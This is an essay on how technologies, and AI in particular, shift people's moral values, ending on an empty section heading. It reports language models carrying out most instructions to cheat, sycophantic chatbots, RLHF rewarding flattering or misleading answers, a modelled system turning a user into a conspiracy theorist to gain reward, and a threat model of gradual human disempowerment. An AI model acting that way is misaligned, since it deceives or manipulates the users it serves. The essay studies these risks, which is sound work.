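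Korsgaard's earlier lectures, *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), suggest that a sound value should survive people's learning where it came from. People can step back from an inclination and ask whether they have reason to act on it. A villager can say "I think night fires are harmless because we have tiled roofs" without embarrassment. A planter who said "I think slavery is good because cotton is expensive" could hardly expect anyone, including himself, to take the opinion seriously. A woman raised to feel ashamed of sex might accept that her parents were protecting her from poverty, and then see no reason to stay ashamed once she has reliable contraception.

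But the same circumstances may have shaped the standards people use when they reflect. Aristotle was as reflective as anyone and still endorsed slavery. Street's remark about contaminated tools applies here, though less strongly, because options rarely affect all of a person's values at once. Korsgaard thinks reflection leads people to value humanity in everyone, which would rule out Aristotle's conclusion, but many philosophers doubt that reflection alone can do this.

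### The fox and the grapes

People who have had few options for a long time may sincerely endorse what they have, much as the worker at the chemical plant came to prefer his job. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed such *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), using the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes his mind without choosing to or noticing, and the change spares him frustration.

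Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000), which draws on her visits to India, describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, but who did not consider their condition unhealthy until a government programme gave them something to compare it with. A development agency that asked them only whether they were satisfied would have concluded that they needed little. Nussbaum therefore judges policies partly by a list of things people should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and controlling their surroundings, whether or not they have asked for them. Critics worry that outsiders will use such a list to overrule poor women who understand their situation well and are making the best of it.

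Adjusting to one's limits is often sensible. Nussbaum thinks a child who gives up the wish to fly like a bird is probably better off for it. But the fox had no good reason to change his mind about the grapes, because he hadn't tasted them and the height of the vine is no evidence of how they taste.

Elster suggested that a reversal can help distinguish the two. If the vine is lowered, the fox who only adapted may want grapes again, while the fox who tasted one will still leave them alone. But this test isn't enough by itself, because villagers who went back to thatch would also change their minds, without having deceived themselves about anything. One also has to ask whether the change in options affects the thing people have changed their minds about. Tiles affect the danger of a fire, but the lack of a well doesn't affect whether dirty water makes people ill.

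New technology can end an adaptive preference as well as create one. A woman who said she had never wanted paid work may find that she does once a washing machine makes it possible. But the job itself or advertisements may have created this wish, so its appearance alongside new options doesn't prove that she had it all along.

### Was slavery always wrong?

A realist will say that slavery was wrong in 1700 and that new options helped people notice. Realists can also accept that options change what is right in a particular case. For example, the principle that one should never expose neighbours to great danger for a small gain can rule out fires under thatch but permit them under tiles. It is less clear whether the deepest grounds of morality could change. *Changing Our Nature* discusses this question for followers of Aristotle who base ethics on the human form of life. Realists mainly need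 to explain why a change in options would have brought people closer to the truth. The most promising explanations are that people lost a bias or learned from experiment.

Street is a constructivist. She describes a kind of view on which a judgement about what someone has reason to do is true if it would survive when that person tested all their value judgements against one another. Moral truth then depends on people's values, so a cause of those values is not automatically a distortion. Dale and Saad compare morality to etiquette, which nobody could debunk by showing that custom produced it. Constructivists can still say that a man is wrong to think it permissible to treat outsiders worse, if that belief would not survive his own scrutiny, and a new alternative may force him to scrutinise it.

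But on this view, a slaveholder whose values were all consistent would be making no mistake, however much his slaves suffered. Street has accepted a similar conclusion about an imaginary, perfectly consistent Caligula who values torture. The view also implies that technology can change what is right for people by changing what they care about most deeply.

A relativist holds that slavery was acceptable by some societies' standards and wrong by others', and that there is no further fact that either group missed. On this view, the debunking argument has no force, because moral beliefs never tracked anything beyond those standards. *Respect for Persons and the Evolution of Morality* describes a tradition, including David Hume, that treats moral codes as products of particular histories, partly due to chance. Such a history concerns only social morality, but Morris goes further and, in Ranalli's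 reading, thinks the Taliban's repressive values are wrong only in being out of date. Such a relativist can explain why people abandoned slavery but can't say that they corrected an error, except by the standards they now have.

### When a change counts as progress

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell limit moral progress, in their stricter sense, to improvements that involve people's moral powers, such as better reasoning, stronger moral motivation, better concepts, or concern for people they had ignored. If a new crop ended a famine and people stole less, the world would be better from a moral point of view, but the change would not count as progress in this sense because nobody would have become morally better or wiser.

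By this standard, moral progress depends on what people do with a new option. A planter who frees his slaves because they have become unprofitable contributes to a good result without making moral progress. A shopper who learns that she can do without slave-grown sugar, thinks about the harm to the people who grow it, and stops buying it may have made some, even though an alternative prompted her to think.

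Dropping a rule can also be progress. Buchanan and Powell call it proper demoralisation when people stop condemning something that was never wrong, and one of their examples is premarital sex. But if the prohibition protected women and children when contraception was poor, dropping it may be more like repealing the village's ban on fires.

They also argue that people extend concern to outsiders more readily when they are safe from disease, violence and hunger, and withdraw it when they feel threatened. Technology can therefore support moral progress by making people safer, and a later technology that made them poor or frightened could undo that progress.

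## What AI adds to people's options and takes away

As of late 2026, someone with a phone can ask an AI system to write an essay, fill in a tax return, keep them company, or choose a birthday present and pay for it. Each of these is a new option or a much cheaper version of an old one. The earlier cases suggest that moral views may change in response, but ChatGPT, the chatbot that first made such systems widely used, is only four years old. Researchers have measured what people do with AI much more often than what they think is right.

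### Handing a dishonest job to a machine

Someone who wants to cheat usually has to lie or ask someone else to lie, and most people find both uncomfortable. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether a machine makes cheating easier. In the first of 13 experiments, 597 people saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported their own rolls. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

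| Who reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, following a rule the participant gave for each number on the die | 75% |
| A machine, trained on example reports that the participant chose | 50% |
| A machine, following a dial that the participant set | 15% |

Participants who gave the machine a rule had to spell out the lie, for example by telling it to report a six when the die showed a two. Those who used the dial, which ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", could get the same result without describing the lie. Some people who turned the dial partway may not have thought they were cheating, which is one reason such an interface is risky.

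In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were almost the same as in the first. About half delegated whichever method they had, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so when the method was vaguer. So people don't seem to have sought a way to hide their dishonesty from themselves, though many used one when they had it.

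When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and in the die task they asked machines for it no more often than they asked people. But machines were more likely than people to comply. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% in the die task and about 60% in another task, where participants could hide income from a tax that went to the Red Cross. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to each user's instructions, but developers can't write one for every kind of lie. Companies have since replaced these models, so the exact rates are out of date.

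An employer who wants false accounts runs the risk that the bookkeeper will refuse. A compliant machine removes that risk, which makes wrongdoing easier without changing anybody's view of it. The experiments don't show that participants came to think better of lying. Köbis and colleagues asked about moral emotions but found no clear pattern in the answers. In the later experiments, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. Months of delegated cheating might weaken people's objections to it, as dissonance theory predicts, but these experiments were too short to test that. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes another possibility, in which AI doesn't change anyone's preferences directly but changes which preferences are advantageous, and so which ones spread.

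### Whose essay it is

Students can now have a chatbot write their assignments. In Pondering AI's *Technical Morality with John Danaher*, Danaher uses this as an example of a new option that raises a new moral question, because people disagree about whether schools should allow it.

At first, approval did not obviously rise with use. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American teenagers who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024. The share who thought using it to write essays was acceptable was 20% in 2023 and 18% in 2024, though the 2023 figure covers only teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT. A year may be too short for views to change, and students who used ChatGPT may have felt differently from those who didn't.

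Schools have gone back and forth on whether to allow AI. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) and lifted the block a few months later. In September 2026, the city announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools for pupils from age two through eighth grade. It covers about 600,000 children, roughly two-thirds of the district, according to *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*. High school students may still use AI for specific purposes. Later the same day, Los Angeles said it would remove generative AI from all students' district devices for the school year.

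These bans change a norm, since two large institutions now forbid something they had allowed. But they are weak evidence that people have come to see AI-written work as dishonest. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, reports that both policies grew out of parents' concern about technology in schools generally. Parents also have practical reasons to hesitate about AI in schools. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes some studies in which AI tutors improved learning and others that linked AI-assisted essays to weaker critical thinking. A parent who wants a ban out of concern for students' critical thinking may not object to an adult using AI at work.

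Teachers kept their access. This is defensible, because pupils write essays for practice, which isn't why teachers write worksheets. Danaher points to a double standard that is harder to defend. Many professors say students have a duty to disclose their use of AI but are unsure whether they themselves have the same duty in their research. Academic journals now often ask for a declaration, yet some published papers contain sentences that a chatbot plainly wrote.

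The new option also takes something away from students who don't use it. A student could once show that she understood a book by writing a good essay at home. Now her teacher can't be sure who wrote it, so the essay proves much less, even if she has never used a chatbot. Competition can also hurt her. Suppose the ten best essays in a class get an A and hers is the eighth best. If five students below her start using AI and overtake her, she drops to thirteenth and loses her A, although her essay is as good as before. She is in much the same position as the women who declined contraception after men had stopped promising marriage.

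Danaher and Sætra discuss the philosopher Ian Carter's view that a new option makes people freer overall, but not if it merely replaces an old one. The student can now have AI write her essay, but she can no longer prove that she wrote one herself. By a simple count she is as free as before, but she may reasonably care more about the option she lost.

### Company from a machine

Lonely people have long been able to talk to a pet or write in a diary. Now they can also talk to an AI companion, which answers at any hour and requires nothing in return. In a 2025 survey by the American charity Common Sense Media, 72% of teenagers said they had tried an AI companion, and about half used one regularly. About a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends.

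In a Pew survey the same year, half of American adults expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and only 5% expected it to make them better. These surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't show whether using a companion leads people to approve of it. Finding that out would require surveying the same people repeatedly, preferably starting before they first use a companion.

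People also lack a settled concept for the AI systems they talk to. Danaher told Pondering AI that it is unclear whether to class these systems as tools, colleagues or friends, and that companies may benefit from the confusion. The classification matters morally because people owe friends things they don't owe tools. Someone who ignores a friend for a month, for example, should probably apologise.

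AI may also change what people feel they owe each other, though this effect is hard to measure. A son who lives far from his widowed mother may feel guilty about how seldom he visits. If he gives her an AI companion that she enjoys, he may feel less guilty, because she is no longer alone all day. So a technology can give people an excuse for not fulfilling a duty, as well as take one away. His sister might think that leaving their mother with a machine is worse than leaving her alone. If enough families bought companions, care homes might employ fewer people to sit with residents. A resident who wanted human company could then lose that option without ever agreeing to the substitute.

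### Letting AI decide

Chatbots used to give advice and leave the user to act on it, but personal agents can also act for the user. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI has opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. A Dot can send email and buy things through the accounts its owner connects.

The best evidence on how people hand over personal decisions comes from chatbot conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models classify the conversations and looked only at summaries. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and add instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours" before sending. In others,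 Claude told users that a partner or relative was "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the users themselves valued.

Users systematically handed over their moral judgement in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. In about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, a classifier found at least a moderate risk that the user would form false beliefs, make judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The figure for software development was under 1%. The risk was also higher among users emotionally attached to the chatbot.

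About 1 conversation in 5,600 showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of a user taking on values that weren't their own. But they relied on signs such as regret, which someone whose values had really changed would not feel, so their method is much better at detecting a bad decision than a change of values.

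The 2025 Pew survey found that about two-thirds of American adults thought AI should have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and nearly three-quarters thought the same about advising people on their faith. Again, there is no earlier survey to compare these answers with.

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether humans should hand decision-making power to AI. Axios's *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand this power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said humans should stay in charge. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering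 free will. He distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

The distinction is clear at the extremes, but a person could move from one side to the other in small steps. Someone might let an agent choose their groceries, then their charities, and eventually ask it how to vote. The dispute shows that a few people who work closely with AI already think it could be right to hand over power, but it is little evidence of what the public thinks.

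### Equality when machines supply the ability

In rich economies, people who are clever, or seem clever, tend to get better jobs. Many people think a fair society should therefore give every child a chance to develop and prove their ability. *Generative AI and the Future of Equality Norms* (Danaher, 2024) argues that AI could unsettle this norm by changing how ability is distributed. It cites early, tentative evidence of an "inverse skills bias", where AI helps less able people more. For example, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers by 15% on average. The least experienced and least skilled workers gained most, while the best gained little.

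It matters whether this pattern lasts. Suppose one worker writes 10 good reports a month and another writes 20. If AI adds 10 to each total, they write 20 and 30, and the better worker goes from writing twice as many as the other to writing 50% more. If AI doubles each total, they write 20 and 40, and the gap grows from 10 reports to 20. A tool that does part of the work for everybody is more like the first case, and one that helps people with good judgement more is more like the second.

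If AI does narrow the gap, Danaher expects it to affect both the means and the purpose of equal opportunity. A school might do more for poor children by giving them good AI than extra lessons. Employers might also have less reason to look for the most able applicant, which would weaken one of the main reasons for holding a fair contest. In the longer run, he thinks AI might make equality a lower priority or change what equality norms are about. For instance, people might argue about who owns the machines instead of who gets into university.

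More equal ability need not bring more equal respect. In *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use*, Dupree and Liang (2026) suggest that people from low-status groups may turn to AI because they fear that others will look down on them. Readers who suspect AI use may then judge them as less capable or less sincere than they would judge someone else. One employee could get less credit than another for an equally good memo. Dupree and Liang propose this as a cycle that researchers should look for. Danaher's argument is also mostly a forecast, and neither work shows that norms of equality have changed yet.

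### If nobody needs people's work

A more alarming forecast starts from the thought that powerful people treat ordinary people well partly because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its own institutions without any AI system setting out to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

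1. Firms and states have needed people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which gave them reasons to educate people, keep them healthy and listen to them.
2. AI becomes able to do most of this work better or more cheaply.
3. Firms and states that go on relying on people fall behind those that don't, so most of them switch.
4. People can then no longer get their way by striking or refusing to cooperate, and institutions have less reason to serve them.
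5. AI also produces more and more of the culture people take in. Cultures once had to keep their members alive and productive in order to last, but that pressure disappears.
6. Each loss makes the others worse. People with less money have less say in politics, for example, and so can't protect what money they have left.

This argument is about influence, and it extends to moral respect only if people tend to stop respecting those they don't need. Morris's account of why equality spread gives some support to that idea. Zelizer's history of childhood counts against it, because Americans came to treasure their children more as the children stopped earning. Rich countries also spend a great deal on pensioners. But children have parents who love them and pensioners can vote, so neither case shows what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

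*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the machines, so if nobody earned wages, all income would go to human owners of capital. Governments could tax any income AI systems received, and human customers would still decide which films and news services made money. The people running the leading states and companies could also ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to agree on a response. On this view, a small group of people holding extreme power is much more likely than humanity as a whole losing power.

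This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but it is much weaker against the claim that ordinary people would. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to owners of capital. The poorer nine-tenths of the population get 50 of the wages and own a quarter of the capital, so they receive 60 in total. AI then raises output to 300 and eliminates wages. Their income rises to 75, a quarter of the new output, but their share has fallen from 60% to 25%, and the economy no longer depends on their work. Welzel would expect them to have less power to claim the freedoms they want, whatever their income.

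*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that the problem would emerge slowly, so people could deal with it along the way. But their power to respond would shrink at the same time. A general strike works only while employers need workers, so people who waited for clear proof of the danger might wait too long. Voting would remain effective longer than striking, provided those in power continued to respect elections.

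Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues' argument for leaving out conflict. He says they describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, and that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. The school bans are a small example of people deciding not to, at least for a year. But a school district can give up pupils' chatbots without losing much, while a company or an army that gave up AI might lose to a rival, so resistance there would probably need agreements that also bind competitors.

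People might also get more of what they want by handing decisions to AI, if AI systems were wiser than politicians and reliably served everyone's interests. But this might not protect people from ruinous competition. Countries in an arms race could each have an excellent AI negotiator and still fail to reach an agreement, because each negotiator would be serving one side.

### What sets AI apart from earlier technologies

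AI is changing how people study, work, make friends and cheat, all in the same few years, whereas the cotton gin changed one stage of one industry and the pill mainly affected sex and childbearing. This makes AI's moral effects harder to trace. Economists could compare American states to study the pill, but most countries got the same chatbots within months of one another, so few places went without AI long enough to serve as a comparison.

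AI has also spread unusually fast. Sharma and colleagues report that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by 2025, within three years of its release. By contrast, many young single women in the United States waited about a decade for the pill. Parents mostly teach their children the moral rules they learned when they were young, and today's parents learned none about chatbots. School boards and technology companies are therefore writing many of the first rules. The next generation may grow up with quite different options before anyone knows whether those rules were good.

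The third difference is that AI itself gives moral advice. Earlier inventions changed what people could do, but people still got their opinions about what they should do from one another. A woman with a new washing machine learned from advertisements and neighbours how clean a collar should be. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter to an estranged brother can also ask it whether to forgive him.

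Such advice can affect behaviour. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), participants read advice before privately rolling a die and reporting the result for money. Advice that encouraged lying made people lie more, whether a person or a language model had written it. Advice that encouraged honesty did not make people more honest. Participants may have welcomed permission to do what already earned them money, and lying for a few cents is a poor guide to how people treat their family. But a chatbot that tends to tell its users they are in the right could have a similar effect on a very large number of people. Users may encourage this tendency, because those in Sharma and colleagues' study rated conversations more favourably than usual when the conversations risked distorting their beliefs or judgements, and companies use such ratings to train their models.

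## Systems that track values they are changing

Companies make chatbots helpful largely by training them on human approval. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The company uses their choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. It then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. Recommender systems, which choose what to show people on sites such as YouTube, learn from cruder signs of approval such as clicks. In both cases engineers treat people's preferences as fixed while the system learns to satisfy them.

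But some preferences change because of what the system does. If chatbots make it normal to have a machine write a letter of condolence, the people who rate next year's chatbot may approve of such letters more than this year's raters do. The company would then be fitting its product to opinions its earlier product helped form. This is a *feedback loop*, in which AI changes people's options, the new options change their values, and developers fit AI to the changed values.

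In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) find that most other approaches to alignment also treat people's wishes as settled, whether they infer those wishes from behaviour or combine the conflicting wishes of many people. Collecting fresh ratings every year doesn't remove the problem, because the new ratings come from people who have spent the year with the old system.

### A model in which preferences move

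Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Engineers usually describe an agent that acts step by step as a Markov decision process, which has one fixed reward function to score each step. The new model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), has a different reward function for each state of mind a person might be in. Its parts are:

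- S, the states the world can be in.
- Θ, the states of mind the person can be in. Each one, θ, covers everything that affects how they judge events, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the chance that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ after the system takes action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to that step.

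Because the probability of θ′ depends on a, what the system does now can change how the person scores its later actions. Engineers then have to decide which of the person's states of mind to use for the scores, since the mathematics doesn't determine that choice.

### Ten years of lesson plans

Suppose a teacher plans her own lessons. Under her present preferences, a year of doing this is worth 5 to her and a year of leaving it to an AI assistant is worth 3, because she enjoys the work. If the assistant offers to do it cheaply, she accepts because the offer comes at ten o'clock on a Sunday night. From the second year, planning her own lessons is worth 2 to her and delegating is worth 8. If the assistant never offers, her preferences don't change.

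| Which preferences score the decade | Offer | No offer |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has in each year | 3 + 9 × 8 = 75 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Those she has at the start | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Those she has at the end | 10 × 8 = 80 | 10 × 5 = 50 |

The 80 in the last row is based on her new preferences and the 50 on her old ones, because she ends the decade with new preferences only if the assistant makes the offer. A decade without the offer would score 10 × 2 = 20 by her new preferences. So no offer is better by her old preferences, 50 to 30, and the offer is better by her new ones, 80 to 20. A rule that allowed the offer only if it was better by both sets of preferences would forbid it.

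How far ahead the assistant plans also matters. When scores are added up year by year, making an offer scores 3 over one year, compared with 5 for not making it. Over two years, it scores 3 + 8 = 11, compared with 10. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. A system that adds up yearly scores will bring about the change if it plans far enough ahead and the average yearly score after the change can be higher than the best average without it.

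The year-by-year total also assumes that an 8 from the later teacher means as much as an 8 from the earlier one. If she has merely become more generous with high marks, so that her later scores should count for half, the offer's total is 3 + 9 × 4 = 39, which is less than the alternative's 50. The rule that both sets of preferences must approve avoids this problem because it never compares one set's scores with the other's.

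### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for what a system should aim at. In the table, R_θ is short for R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), the score for step t. The sums run from step 0 to step H − 1, where H is the planning horizon, and E is the expected value. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing.

| Notion | What the policy should do | Lesson plans |
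|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Maximise E[Σ R_θt], using the state of mind at each step | Offer |
| Final reward | Maximise E[Σ R_θH], using the last state of mind | Offer |
| Initial reward | Maximise E[Σ R_θ0], using the first state of mind | No offer |
| Natural shifts reward | Maximise E[Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under π_noop) R_θ] | No offer |
| Constrained real-time reward | Maximise E[Σ R_θt], but leave the course of θ as it would be under π_noop | No offer |
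| Myopic reward | Maximise E[R_θt], looking one step ahead | No offer |
| Privileged reward | Maximise E[Σ R_θ*], where θ* is the state of mind the designers think correct | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | Do at least as well as π_noop for every θ, and leave no way to do better for one θ without doing worse for another | No offer |

Real-time reward resembles the goal of a recommender system trained to gather clicks over a long period, since each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first step of the change at −100 and every later step at 100, so converting him produces a net gain in reward if the system plans for three or more steps.

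Final reward leaves even more room for influence, because it ignores what the person wanted earlier. Under this rule, the assistant should offer to plan the teacher's lessons even if it looks only one year ahead, because by the end of that year she scores delegation at 8. RLHF resembles final reward because people rate an answer after reading it, so an answer that flatters or misleads them can get a high rating.

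Initial reward protects the teacher's love of planning, but it would protect any other starting point just as well. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would win him back if he began to have doubts. A society-wide system that followed American opinion in 1938 would have kept advising married women not to take jobs. Initial reward can also push people away from where they started. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his first ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he then scores every step at −10.

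Natural shifts reward judges the system by the preferences a person would have developed without it. This avoids freezing the person's first preferences, but it gives the system no credit for helping them develop better ones, and it would still lead the system to make Derek a poet. Constrained real-time reward forbids the system from changing how a person's preferences develop, which often leaves it nothing to do. That would be a strange rule for a tutor or a therapy program, since people use those in order to change.

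Myopic reward removes the incentive to influence people gradually. But a system that looks only one step ahead will show clickbait, which gets a click now and loses trust later, while a system that looks further ahead might not. Privileged reward is only as good as the designers' choice of θ*, and it can still lead people away from that state of mind, as happens to Derek if θ* is his first ambition.

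Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") because each of the other seven can leave a person worse off than having no system at all, by the standards of at least one state of mind they might be in. The drawback is that ParetoUD can rule out help that a person objects to in only one state of mind. A smoker could be denied help with quitting because they don't want it during a craving, although they want it whenever the craving passes.

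So each rule either permits influence that people may not want or rules out too much. The examples are tiny and invented, but one counterexample shows that a rule can fail. Carroll and colleagues also assumed that the system knows exactly what a person's preferences are and how they will change, so better data wouldn't solve the problem. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people help one another tolerably well without a theory of whose preferences count.

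### Influence without persuasion

In this model, a system influences someone whenever their preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. It can do this through persuasion, by what it tells people, or through options, by changing what people can do and how difficult or expensive it is. A developer can try to reduce persuasion by not rewarding it, but this would do much less to stop influence through options.

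A second teacher values planning her own lessons at 5 and delegating at 6 from the start. An assistant with no interest in her future preferences would make the offer, because she already wants it. Of the eight rules, only constrained real-time reward forbids it. If her preferences then shift to 2 and 8, like her colleague's, she loses most of her pleasure in planning lessons, even though nobody has argued with her or deceived her and both her old and new preferences approve of the result. She may never miss that pleasure, but if the company closes after a few years, she will get 2 a year from her own planning, where she used to get 5.

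*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that chatbots can persuade people on moral questions. In the study, 53 people rated the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They discussed four acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and four with a neutral chatbot. When participants had judged an act harshly, the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, and their average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later. When they had judged an act mildly, it argued for strictness, and the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people provided data for this comparison. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations.

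The persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme answers tend to drift that way when people repeat a test. The neutral conversations would not reveal such a drift, because ratings of the acts they covered started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report further checks that rule out drift as the explanation, but the study had so few participants that the size of the chatbot's effect is uncertain.

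A chatbot told not to persuade people may still influence them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 Americans write advice for strangers with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where a partner didn't want to live. Before one of the dilemmas, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. Afterwards, those who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight than the readers to personal aims relative to obligations to others, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Most of the change was in values such as achievement and power. By the next dilemma, the difference had almost disappeared. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time may explain part of the effect.

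Experiments on influence through options are newer and mostly concern whom people turn to for comfort or advice. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After five minutes of conversation, 70.1% of those assigned to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a person. Being assigned to the AI made people more likely to choose an AI for next time even if they had first asked for a human.

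The AI had instructions to be supportive, not to recommend itself, so this looks more like the effect of trying an option than of hearing an argument. It may be only verdict change, because people afterwards thought AI gave better emotional support than they had expected.

In a 28-day study that the same team ran with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds a caution about a separate report by Fang and colleagues on other outcomes of four weeks of chatbot use. In the updated version of that report, the assigned type of conversation had no significant effect on those outcomes. People who used the chatbot more did worse on some of them, but they had chosen how much to use it, so heavy use may have been a symptom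 rather than a cause.

A new option can also make an old one seem worse. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal matters with an AI that consistently took their side, and others with a neutral one. By the end, those with the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their social life, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent just as much time with other people. As with the teacher's lesson planning, the old option had presumably not become worse, but it felt worse next to the new one.

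In another of their studies, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. A company that trains its chatbot on such preferences could unintentionally harm its users' friendships.

Using AI may also make it harder to go back to working without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading task in which people who had worked with AI solved 76% of the later problems without it, compared with 89% for people who had never had it. They also gave up on more problems. The task measured performance, not values, but the second teacher would face the same difficulty if her assistant disappeared.

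*Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026) reports that some students learning to program found their own effort less worthwhile simply because they knew AI was available and classmates could get similar results with less work. None of these experiments followed people for years, though most of the historical changes in moral belief took that long.

### What would have happened anyway

To say how much a system has changed someone, we need to know what they would have been like without it. That was easy for the first teacher, because only she had an assistant. Now suppose all her colleagues have one too, and her head expects the polished plans that assistants produce. Her preferences then shift to 2 and 8 from the second year even if her own assistant never makes the offer. Over the decade, she scores 5 + 9 × 2 = 23 without the offer and 75 with it.

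Under natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward, her assistant was not supposed to make the offer, but now it should, because her preferences will change whatever it does. The same is true for every other teacher in the school. Each assistant passes the test because of all the others, so each maker can truthfully say that its own product changed nobody's preferences, although together the products changed everyone's. ParetoUD still forbids the offer, because the teacher's original preferences count against it.

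Large parts of some countries may already be in this position. Surveys cited in *Tailored to you* (2026) found that around a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults use AI every day. An experimenter can take AI away from a randomly chosen group for a month, but they will still live among users. Their behaviour would help measure the effect of a person's own access to AI, but not the effect of everyone having it.

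Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that there may no longer be a baseline of human views unaffected by AI. Developers can keep machine-written text out of training data by filtering it out, using text from before chatbots, or paying people to write something new. But the people they pay may have formed their opinions with a chatbot's help. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that nobody knows how often people let AI make important decisions for them, so the size of the problem is unclear.

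Developers learn from what people express, which isn't always what they think. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes randomised trials in which AI assistance changed the views and judgements in people's writing. A model trained on such writing could learn opinions the writers don't hold.

Surveys from 2021, the last full year before ChatGPT, are a cleaner baseline. But opinions would have changed since then even without AI, and nobody can say by how much. A system that stuck to the 2021 answers would also be following initial reward, which risks lock-in.

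### The lock-in hypothesis

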